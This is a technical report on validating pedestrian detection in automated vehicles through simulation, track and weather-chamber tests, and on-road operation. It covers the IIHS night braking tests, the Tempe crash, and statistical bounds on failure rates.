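### Measuring the perception gap

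Testers measure the perception gap by pairing real scenes with synthetic copies that have the same camera position and objects. They can compare the images, the network's outputs or the final verdicts, and the three comparisons may give different results.

Safaei and colleagues used 96 image pairs based on KITTI, a collection of real street recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic copy that follows the same camera path. Each of their generators redrew the scenes in the style of the synthetic copy. They scored image quality by structural similarity to that copy, where 1 means identical. They then used a network to mark the drivable area in the generated image and in the real photograph, and divided the area marked in both by the area marked in either, so that 1 means complete agreement.

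| Generator | Structural similarity to the synthetic copy | Drivable-area agreement with the real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| One of the three failed generators | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The plain generator had the best image score of the ten, and the failed one had the best drivable-area score. The two scores used different references, which may explain part of the contrast. Even so, a tester who relied on the drivable-area score alone would have chosen visibly broken images, and a good image score did not guarantee that the network would behave as it did on real photographs.

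The network could rely on different evidence even when the scores on both measures were good. In 426 of the 2,880 combinations of scene, generator and network that the researchers examined, the image and output looked faithful but the maps of the evidence behind the output differed markedly. The cut-offs were rankings within the same set of results, so this 15 per cent does not estimate how often the problem occurs in general. In 60 pairs from two further scenes, output agreement was still nearly uncorrelated with the distance between the maps. The rank correlation ranged from −0.07 to −0.02, where −1 would mean that better output agreement always came with closer maps.

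The 2025 model-car experiment shows how to trace a wrong simulation result to perception. A second driving system on the same car detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network, and passed their positions to a planner. On the harder course, it failed in none of the eight simulated runs but in four of the eight real ones, with two collisions and two departures from the track. When the researchers bypassed the detector and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs, and the gap between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

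This makes lidar perception the likely cause of the false confidence, even though the simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. At the same throttle settings, it travelled about 30 per cent further than the real car, and its left turns were far too tight. The substitution requires a separate detector, so it cannot isolate perception in a network that maps images directly to steering. The test was also small, and the researchers repeated the real runs until they had at least four successes, so the 50 per cent failure rate is rough. The track was indoors, so the test did not cover sun or rain.

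### What 235 studies measured

The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers rarely connect these levels of comparison. The team searched 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. About 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap, and the rest only measured it.

Perception was a target in 105 studies, of which 56 dealt with cameras, 23 with lidar, 10 with radar and 16 with several sensors. To reduce the gap between simulation and reality, 41 studies generated or altered content with techniques such as neural networks, and 28 used physical sensor models, half of them for lidar alone. Only six of the physical-model studies focused on cameras, where exposure and flare matter most.

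Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the main measures into four families: sensor or perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Of the studies, 107 compared sensor or perception data, but only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used more than one family, nine used at least three and three used all four. Using several families does not prove that a study traced an image error through to a changed verdict, and the researchers could not determine how many studies did.

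That link is essential because an error that is harmless in one test can change the outcome of another. In the low-sun example, the car detects the pedestrian at 45 metres and stops 6 metres short, so a 1-metre error in detection distance would not cause a collision. If the car detected the pedestrian at 39.5 metres, it would stop only 0.5 metres short, and the same error could cause one.

Tests in controlled weather are also rare, with only three of the 235 studies using a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray. Recorded datasets were the most common source of reference data for studies that included perception, but they can confirm a simulator only in the conditions they cover. The survey covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out industrial reports, and manufacturers may have better evidence than they publish.

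### The PRISSMA trials

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, tried to make simulation usable in vehicle approval. Its evaluation framework first defines the real service, then places the real system on a controlled test site and reproduces both in a digital twin, a simulated copy of that site. The assessor therefore has matched physical and simulated tests from the start.

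Gruyer and colleagues also validated parts of the sensor model separately. They photographed standard targets on a camera test bench and simulated the same photographs in a digital twin of the bench. A chart of dots shows lens distortion, an evenly lit target shows noise and a colour chart shows colour errors. They compared three real cameras with their models for distortion and vignetting, the darkening of an image towards its corners. Unlike a single similarity score for a whole street, these bench tests can show why a simulated image is wrong. The project also built a digital twin of a rain-making facility.

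*Homologation Tests Protocols & Strategy*, by Regnier, Piperno and colleagues, describes the project's trials at an intermediate stage. One trial, by the public bodies Cerema and LNE, was to combine physical, simulated and mixed tests, but had not yet produced results. The report is more useful for the approval problems it identifies. One is that developers can train a network on a published catalogue of dangerous scenarios, so a good score may show only that the network has learned the test. The report suggests that technical services could give manufacturers secret, randomised scenarios near the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) to run in their own simulators.

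Secret scenarios would make it harder to train for the test, but they would not reveal a weak sensor model. A manufacturer whose simulator does not model lens flare could pass every secret low-sun scenario, so the assessor must examine the simulator as well as the scores.

### Assessing credibility

A credibility assessment is the documented check that a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles cover this check in Annex III, Part 4 of Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission says in the recitals that the regulation needs criteria for judging manufacturers' validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains, the linked programs that simulate the test. The regulation's definition of operational safety expressly covers hazards from missed detections and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. The regulation also gives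 low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario.

For the low-sun test, the assessment should begin with a precise claim, because "the simulator is realistic" is too vague to test. The manufacturer might state that the simulator predicts the distance of first detection to within 3 metres, for one camera and one software version, on wet roads in low sun. The manufacturer also needs to record the version of each program, the source of its data and any known omissions, such as dirt on the lens.

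Engineers then verify that the programs calculate what they are supposed to. Doubling the exposure time should double a pixel's electron count until the pixel saturates, and halving the simulator's time step should not change the test result. These checks find programming and calculation errors, but they do not test how well the model represents the real world.

During validation, engineers look for that second kind of error by comparing the simulator with physical tests that they did not use to adjust it. For a claim about detection, they need to compare detection distances and verdicts as well as images. They then estimate the remaining uncertainty. Gruyer and colleagues include a statistical scheme for identifying the sources of uncertainty, quantifying each one, carrying them through the simulation and combining them into a total for the prediction. Running the same simulation a thousand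 times would reduce random variation but would not correct a missing flare effect.

The assessor can then decide whether the uncertainty is small enough for the claim. If a plausible error could change a pass into a fail, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues suggest treating the verdict as unresolved. The assessor also needs to determine separately which parts of the ODD the accepted result covers.

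### From tested points to the rest of the ODD

Manufacturers cannot repeat every simulated test physically, so they validate the simulator at some points of the ODD and rely on it at others. According to the mapping study, the UN's guidelines for assessing automated driving recommend that manufacturers justify any such extrapolation.

A justification needs a limit on how quickly the simulator's error can change. Let E(c) be the error in detection distance under condition c, and let c₀ be a condition in which engineers have measured it. If the error changes by at most L for each unit of difference between the conditions, then

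E(c) ≤ E(c₀) + L·|c − c₀|

Suppose engineers validate the simulator with the sun 50 and 30 degrees above the horizon and find an error of 1 metre each time. They want to use it at 10 degrees. If the error can change by no more than 0.1 metres per degree, it is at most 3 metres at 10 degrees. The simulated car stopped 6 metres short of the pedestrian, so it would still pass with an error that large.

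But suppose the camera's view extends only 15 degrees above the horizon. The sun is outside the picture at both validated points and inside it at 10 degrees. Flare and exposure can change sharply over the last few degrees, so the limit of 0.1 metres per degree no longer holds. In the earlier example, leaving out flare changed the detection distance from 30 metres to 45 metres. That 15-metre error is far larger than the 6-metre margin, and it could not have appeared in the two successful comparisons, where the sun was higher.

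A simulator validated under separate conditions may still be wrong when those conditions combine. For example, engineers might validate it for low sun on a dry road and high sun on a wet one, but neither comparison would test low sun reflecting off a wet road. Bench tests of lens flare and separate measurements of wet asphalt would help support the simulator's validity by checking the individual effects, but engineers would still need to show that the simulator combines them correctly.

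Statistical methods do not remove this requirement. Conformal prediction, for example, uses errors from paired simulated and physical tests to calculate a range that should contain a chosen share of future errors. Its standard guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of conditions. The guarantee also applies to cases as a whole, not to each scenario. If the paired tests include no low sun on wet roads, the range provides little information about the error there.

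Validating the simulator at some points in the ODD can therefore support using it at others, when the same physical effects operate at both and engineers have evidence of how fast the simulator's error changes between them. Physical tests targeted at specific conditions provide better evidence of this than tests spread evenly across the ODD. Useful targets include both sides of likely thresholds, such as when the sun enters the camera's view or water starts to reflect like a mirror, and cases where the simulated car barely passes.

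## The controlled stage: tracks, weather chambers and test stands

In the controlled stage, real sensors produce flare and sensor noise, so the tester no longer has to model them. But the tester must create the light and weather, or wait for them, and show that a dummy is a fair substitute for a person.

### One braking test at night

The best-documented tests of this kind cover pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to react to someone in its path. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk while an adult dummy crossed from the left or right. Without braking, the car would have hit the dummy at a point a quarter of the way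 across the car's width.

The researchers set the street lighting at the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux, a measure of the light reaching a surface. A full moon gives well under 1 lux, and a typical office has about 500. The researchers measured the light 1.5 metres above the road, at the height of a person's upper body, where US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

The dummy's visibility depends on its clothing and background as well as the light level in lux. In the same light, a white sweatshirt that reflects 80 per cent is 16 times as bright as a black one that reflects 5 per cent. The clothing must also differ from the background for a camera to distinguish it, so a grey coat can blend into a grey road even under good lighting.

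Satellite positioning and motion sensors recorded the car's speed and position, and cameras filmed the road and the dashboard. These reference measurements need accurate timing, because at 40 km/h a clock error of a tenth of a second shifts the car's recorded position by 1.1 metres. The measurements, like the speed and point of impact in the Santa Monica collision, do not show when the software first detected the person.

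The researchers tested 24 combinations of three lighting levels, four outfits and two crossing directions, all with low-beam headlights. They added two conditions with black clothing and high beams. They allowed up to three runs per condition, but stopped after two consecutive runs in which the car slowed by at least 37 km/h, or by no more than 3 km/h. They counted any contact as a collision, so a car that slowed from 40 to 6 km/h before impact failed, as did one that never braked.

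A test that counts only collisions would also favour a car that brakes at everything. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes truck drivers' complaints that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends had triggered their brakes. A complete test therefore includes runs in which the car should keep driving.

### A dummy for several sensors

A camera responds to a dummy's outline, clothing and movement, radar to how strongly the dummy's body reflects radio waves, and lidar to how much of its near-infrared pulse the clothing reflects. ISO 19206-2, the standard for pedestrian dummies, specifies clothing and skin that reflect 40 to 60 per cent of light at wavelengths of 850 to 910 nanometres.

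In *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021) tested sensors for farm robots. They began with a dummy of a six- to seven-year-old child that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses in its pedestrian tests, but considered it too easy a target for a driverless machine. The standard for driverless industrial trucks calls for a reflectance of only 2 to 6 per cent, so they dressed the dummy in black cotton, which reflected 1.3 to 1.9 per cent.

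The change greatly shortens a lidar's detection range. Cotton that reflects 1.6 per cent of the light returns about one thirty-first as much energy as clothing that reflects 50 per cent. Since the returning energy falls with the square of the distance, the maximum detection range falls by a factor of √31, or about 5.6. A lidar that could barely detect the original dummy at 56 metres in clear air could detect the darker one only within about 10 metres.

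Adapting the dummy for one sensor could make it less realistic for another, so the team also considered its radar reflection. Measurements at 24 GHz showed that clothing had a negligible effect and that the dummy reflected less than an average 28-year-old man. From this, the researchers assumed that the dummy resembled a real child. They planned to keep measuring the cotton's reflectance because outdoor exposure would change it.

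Matching these properties is less conclusive for a neural network than for a simple distance sensor, because a network may also rely on texture, posture or walking rhythm.

The dummy's speed can also decide the result. Meltebrink and colleagues report that Euro NCAP moved its child dummy at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) and its running adult at 8 km/h, while another source put a five-year-old's top running speed at about 3.5 m/s. Suppose a child comes into view 2 metres to the side of a car's path. At the test speed, the child takes 1.44 seconds to reach that path, and a car at 40 km/h covers 16 metres in that time. With a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs just under 16 metres to stop, so it barely passes the test. A child running at top speed reaches the path in 0.57 seconds, when the car has hardly begun to slow. A pass at walking pace therefore doesn't show that the car would stop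 for a child who runs into the road.

### What the night tests found

Kidd and Spivey recorded collisions in 59 per cent of 167 runs with three cars. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. The table shows the two weaker cars' average speed reductions with low beams, taken from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

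| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Black with reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The researchers placed the reflective strips on the dummy's limbs and joints because drivers recognise that moving pattern as a person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy at any light level. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate pieces instead of a complete human form. Road workers wear similar strips, though usually on fluorescent fabric, which the study did not test.

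More light did not always help either. The Honda slowed by 95 per cent for white clothing at 10 lux but by only 62 per cent at 20 lux. Kidd and Spivey saw no evidence that extra lighting made any system worse, and with so few runs the difference may be chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a car that passes in dim light will also pass in brighter light.

The Subaru's one collision was probably more serious than IIHS reported. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80 per cent in that run, but 82 per cent is the car's average for all runs with reflective strips at 10 lux. The number of runs and the stopping rule suggest that there were five in that condition, and the car stopped completely in the other four. If so, it must have slowed by only about 10 per cent before the collision to average 82 per cent. The Subaru's overall average of 98 per cent supports this, because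 it would have rounded to 100 if the car had slowed by 82 per cent in that run.

Other tests show the same weakness in the dark. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier IIHS work in which cars responded later and slowed less at night with low beams than in daylight or with high beams. They also cite crash data in which pedestrian braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but had no such benefit on unlit roads at night. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that most 2022 models with the second-best rating, "advanced", avoided a crossing dummy at 40 km/h with high beams, but most struggled with low beams.

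AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that cars avoided none of the night-time impacts in the American Automobile Association's (AAA) 2019 tests and 60 per cent in 2025. AAA used four vehicles and a robotic adult dummy on a closed course, so the 60 per cent does not describe cars in general. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

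### The US braking standard

NHTSA made automatic braking for pedestrians a legal requirement in May 2024, when it issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers braking for other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records that in November 2024 NHTSA corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian but left most of the rule unchanged.

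Major manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031 and giving small manufacturers until September 2032. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown problems at high speed and in low light, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal also clarifies how far a test speed may vary and adds a check that the system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

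The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the title of its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the change as already made. NHTSA's notice, quoted in Land Line, raises the concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. The track tests have revealed a weakness in darkness, but the proposal would allow manufacturers to sell cars with that weakness for two more years.

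### Fog and rain indoors

Testers can work in darkness on a track every night, but fog and heavy rain are harder to schedule. A weather chamber produces them with nozzles. The tester measures how far away the system detects a dummy in clear air, fills the chamber with fog, waits until an instrument shows the intended visibility, and repeats the measurement. The difference between the two results is the detection distance lost to fog.

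Visibility in this sense is the distance over which fog reduces a light beam to 5 per cent of its original intensity, so the fog density k in the Koschmieder formula is about 3 divided by the visibility. If the fog thins during a test and visibility rises from 50 to 60 metres, the direct light reaching the camera from a dummy 23 metres away increases by about a quarter. Testers therefore need to record the visibility during every run, or they may mistake a change in the fog for a difference between two systems.

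Two fogs with equal visibility can affect an infrared lidar differently if their droplets differ in size. A closed chamber also has no sun, whereas sunlit fog outdoors can fill a camera image with bright haze. The chamber's length limits the test too. The car in the earlier example needed 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, and a shorter chamber could not show whether the car detects a person at that distance.

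Artificial rain has a similar problem. A large raindrop, 5 millimetres across, falls at about 9 m/s outdoors, but one released from rest 3 metres above the camera's line of sight reaches only about 6.5 m/s by the time it crosses that line. A rain gauge measures how much water lands each hour, which depends on both the amount of water in the air and how fast it falls. At the same gauge reading, the chamber would therefore have about 40 per cent more of these drops in front of the camera than outdoor rain would. Some chambers may reduce this error by spraying the drops downwards, but testers would need to measure drop size and speed to know whether they do.

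Chamber tests are most useful for measuring the effect of one disturbance under repeatable conditions. They are much less informative about combinations such as fog, low sun and a dirty lens. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) make this objection to indoor tests in *REDA* and propose an outdoor test stand instead.

### The Osnabrück test stand

The team at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences in Germany built the stand on a farm, between a silo and a field, where sensors are exposed to dust as well as rain and fog. They designed it around a self-driving feed mixer with a top speed of 2 m/s. One motorised frame moves the sensors at up to that speed, and another moves the child dummy at up to 2.3 m/s, each with a positioning accuracy of 1 millimetre. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 sensor systems, including lidars, radars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors.

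The stand repeats the same movements every three hours, day and night, and starts extra runs when its instruments detect conditions such as rain or fog. The dummy zigzags through the zone each sensor is supposed to monitor. Every 6 milliseconds, the computer records the two positions and whether the sensor reports an object. The resulting map shows where the sensor responded, and the team compares this area with the zone the manufacturer had set.

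Most of the published examples come from one single-plane lidar. Meltebrink and colleagues do not describe its software as a trained network, so the results are better evidence about the test method than about learned perception. Fog had the greatest effect among the five weather measurements they compared. When visibility was below 200 metres, the lidar reported objects well outside its set zone, because it was also responding to disturbances such as fog.

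A false response of this kind can hide a missed detection. If a sensor reports only "object present", an echo from fog counts as a detection whenever the dummy is in the zone, even if the sensor has not detected the dummy. The 2021 design therefore compares the dummy's real position with the position the sensor reports, if it reports one. For sensors that report no position, testers could repeat the run without the dummy and see whether the output stays the same.

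The maps also show faults that a single score, such as total area, would miss. A radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 square metres, but the camera's area was continuous, while the radar's was broken into patches with gaps that a person could walk through. The team measured this difference with a compactness score, 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which equals 1 for a circle. The camera scored 0.82 and the radar 0.16.

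Cutting the lidar's reaction time from 320 to 80 milliseconds brought its measured area closer to the set zone. At full speed, the dummy moves 74 centimetres in 320 milliseconds and 18 centimetres in 80. Part of the mismatch was therefore due to delay rather than a failure to detect the dummy.

Over 250 days, the stand made more than 6,000 measurements per sensor. The team sorted rain into 7 classes, visibility into 8, wind into 13, brightness into 5 and humidity into 3, which makes 10,920 combinations. The measurements were too few to cover them all, though many of the combinations cannot occur. The brightness reading does not show whether the sun is shining into a lens, and the team lists the sun's angle as a possible addition. They acknowledge that a single year will not include every kind of extreme weather, and in 2021 they suggested moving the stand into a weather chamber to test rare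 conditions.

### What a run of passes proves

The number of passes sets a limit on what any of these tests can show. Suppose a system fails in a share p of the encounters in one condition class, such as "night, 10 lux, dry road". If the encounters are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester wants the largest failure rate that could still plausibly produce this result. By convention, that is the value of p at which n straight passes would have a probability of 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

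p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate for that condition class is below about 1 per cent. The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula gives upper limits on the failure rate of 63 per cent after three passes and 78 per cent after two. Two clean stops were enough to end testing of a condition in the IIHS study, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Two complete failures are more informative because they show at least that a serious problem exists.

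Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent from 299 to 473. The tester must choose the number of runs and permitted failures beforehand, because continuing until the results look good makes a pass more likely than the calculation assumes. If engineers change the software after a failure, the count should normally start again.

Runs that are nearly identical add less evidence because they share the same causes of success or failure. Suppose a test stand records 240 passes in fog, made up of 20 runs on each of 12 foggy days. If all the runs were independent, the limit would be about 1.2 per cent. If the fog on a given day always produced the same result, the test would contain only 12 independent results, and the limit would be 22 per cent. For cases in between, a rough estimate of the number of independent runs is:

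n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if the runs are independent to 1 if they always give the same result. With 20 runs a day and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 passes count as about 23 independent ones, and the limit is about 12 per cent. A ten-second crossing at Osnabrück produces nearly 1,700 recorded points but counts as one encounter.

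Testers can make better use of a limited budget by varying the dummy's clothing, the background, the day and the direction of approach. They also need to record these details to count the runs in each condition class. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), for farm robots, records the distance, angle, lighting and any obstruction in each trial, and reports detection rates by scenario as well as overall. Reaching the 1 per cent limit in each of the earlier example's 45 combinations of light, road surface and sensor state would take about 13,500 independent passes in total.

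### Training for the test

The calculation also assumes that the test encounters represent the condition class, which is doubtful once developers know the test. The PRISSMA project's warning about published scenarios applies to physical tests too, because developers can buy the same dummy, film thousands of approaches and train on the images.

A high score can mislead even if nobody trains on the dummy, because developers may keep the version that scores best. Suppose 20 versions of a system each fail 10 per cent of the time, and each makes 30 independent test runs. A given version has a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will is 58 per cent. The developer could submit that version with a perfect record, which would seem to show a failure rate below 10 per cent, although the version is no better than the others.

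Kidd and Spivey warn that detailed dummy specifications may encourage systems that work well only for a narrow range of appearances. In the standard IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned an "advanced" night rating but never slowed for dummies wearing the reflective jacket or strips, which shows that a rating for one outfit can be a poor guide to performance with another. The result does not prove that Honda tuned its system to the dummy, since the car also performed poorly with black clothing, and cars with an "advanced" rating often did badly with low beams.

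Consumer ratings exist to make manufacturers improve, so some training for the test is intended. IIHS reports that carmakers are working on night-time detection because its ratings now emphasise it. It is hard to reward that improvement without also rewarding familiarity with one dummy. Kidd and Spivey recommend that test organisations vary the dummy's clothing. Testers could go further by publishing the permitted ranges of clothing, light and movement, then drawing the actual encounters at random after the developer has fixed the software version.

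A mandatory standard has less freedom to do this than a consumer rating, because manufacturers need to know whether a car complies before they sell it. Random draws from a published range are a reasonable compromise. A manufacturer can test the whole range in advance, but cannot prepare only for the few encounters that will decide the result. The 3/n limit then applies only to the published range.

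## The operational stage: from supervised driving to full service

In the operational stage, testers no longer control conditions such as pedestrians' clothing or the height of the sun, and they no longer have an independent record of who was in the scene. Developers enter this stage gradually, letting the machine do more of the driving as they learn how often it fails to detect people.

### From shadow mode to full service

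Developers can begin by running the new software in shadow mode, on a vehicle that a human or an older system controls. The software receives live sensor data and may calculate when it would brake, but its commands never reach the brakes, so other road users face almost no extra risk. With a few hundred such cars, developers could measure within one winter how far away the software first detects people at dusk.

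Shadow mode shares the main weakness of replay, since the software's decisions never change the next frame. The driver's habits also shape the data. If a careful human slows from 50 to 30 km/h in fog, a camera taking ten frames a second records 12 frames instead of seven over ten metres. The software may then seem to cope with fog, but it has been tested only at a speed it would not have chosen.

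The software next drives the car while a trained operator, the safety driver, watches the road and can take over. The software's steering and braking now affect which frames it sees next, and each takeover marks a moment when the operator thought the software was going wrong. The operator shares the risk with pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part, and everyone's safety depends on the operator's attention. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that under the state's 2026 rules, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy a light vehicle.

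Once the operator leaves the car, the developer can no longer count takeovers and has to judge the system by collisions, hard braking, requests for remote help and complaints. Passengers and people on the street now bear the risk without a human backup, so developers start with few cars, streets and hours. In early 2020, Waymo gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, only 5 to 10 per cent of them driverless. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that by that September the company's software had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 without an operator.

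Developers then add districts, night hours and worse weather. Each addition exposes more people to the vehicles and introduces classes of conditions that the earlier counts do not cover. For example, a year of driverless service in dry Phoenix provides little evidence about detection in heavy rain.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software under human supervision struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she crossed the road with a bicycle outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is still the most detailed public account of a failure of supervised driving.

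The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings. But it had no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it kept changing her class, for example from "vehicle" to "other". According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the same findings, it also restarted its tracking with each change, so it had no history from which to work out that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as a stationary obstacle, and a moment later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course.

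A test that checked only whether a box covered her in each frame could have scored much of the car's approach as a success, even though the encounter as a whole was a miss. At 40 mph (64 km/h), with half a second of delay and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 32 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.8 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction of her path more than 1.8 seconds before impact could have prevented the collision.

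The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Hard braking that took hold 0.2 seconds later would still have slowed the car to about 19 mph by the time it hit the pedestrian. But Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off while the software controlled the car. The car slowed only gradually, and it alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

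Uber had in effect relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but she was watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and that the test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

An operator's value as a backup depends on how often she misses the software's failures. Suppose the software fails in one encounter in 1,000. An operator who catches 99 per cent of those failures reduces the rate of uncaught failures to one in 100,000, but one who is looking at a screen leaves it at one in 1,000. Attention is also harder to maintain as the software improves, because the operator has less to do. Darkness and glare can affect the operator and the camera at the same time, so multiplying their separate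 miss rates may underestimate how often both miss.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That shows a repair to one recorded failure. It is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, as is a good score on a published scenario, because in both cases the developers can fit the software to a case they already know.

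### Finding misses that nobody labelled

If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but passes without hitting her, its list of detected objects contains no record of the failure, so engineers have to find it another way.

The easiest way to find people the software missed is to compare sensors. When the software processes camera and lidar data separately and only the lidar detects a person, the camera probably missed them, though engineers must check that the lidar was right. Engineers can also use the overlap between detections to estimate how many people both sensors missed. Suppose the camera detects 950 people, the lidar detects 900, and 855 of these are detected by both. If the sensors' errors are independent, the total number of people is about 950 × 900 / 855 = 1,000. Together the sensors detected 995, so both missed about five.

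Now suppose that fog hides 20 of the 1,000 people from both sensors. The camera and lidar detect about 931 and 882, with 838 in common, and the formula gives a total of 980. Engineers would still estimate that five people went undetected, when the true number was 25. Disagreement between sensors cannot reveal misses with a shared cause, which matter most in bad weather.

Later frames can reveal a pedestrian that a single sensor missed earlier. If the software in a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres, engineers can trace her position back through the previous 36 frames, to 80 metres, and check when she first came into view. This method measures late detection directly, but it cannot find people the software never detected, and it may wrongly count someone hidden behind a parked van as a miss.

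The same reasoning works forward in time, because a person seen in one frame should still be nearby in the next. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 270 vehicles because a stopped car could lose track of someone lying beside it and drive off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Such a system can reveal a person whom every other sensor missed, but only after the car has hit them.

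Takeovers reveal only the missed detections that worried the operator. The operator has no reason to intervene when the software overlooks a person standing safely on the pavement, even though the same error could kill someone who steps off it. An operator blinded by low sun may not intervene either. Not every takeover involves perception, so engineers have to examine the recordings to find the cause.

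Audits can also find harmless misses. People label a sample of recordings without seeing the software's output, then compare the two. The sample must consist of stretches of driving, not encounters the software recorded, because those leave out every person it missed completely. Random sampling also wastes effort on easy conditions. If 1 per cent of encounters are in low sun, an audit of 10,000 encounters includes only about 100 of them. Even if the software missed none of those, its miss rate in low sun could still be about 3 per cent.

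Engineers can use the time and the car's position and heading to calculate when the sun was in front of the camera. They can then audit those periods heavily, without relying on the network to recognise glare. But they still need an independent view, from another vehicle or a roadside camera, to count anyone hidden by glare in the recording.

### Miles, deaths and encounters

Developers could avoid the problem of counting misses by counting deaths, which rarely go unnoticed. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research institute RAND, calculated how much driving that would take. They took the human fatality rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound from the controlled stage then gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher:

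3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

*Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes an estimate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet would need to experience about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count of N is about √N and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's billion-mile comparisons, like those of Volvo and Mobileye, use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the probability of seeing no deaths.

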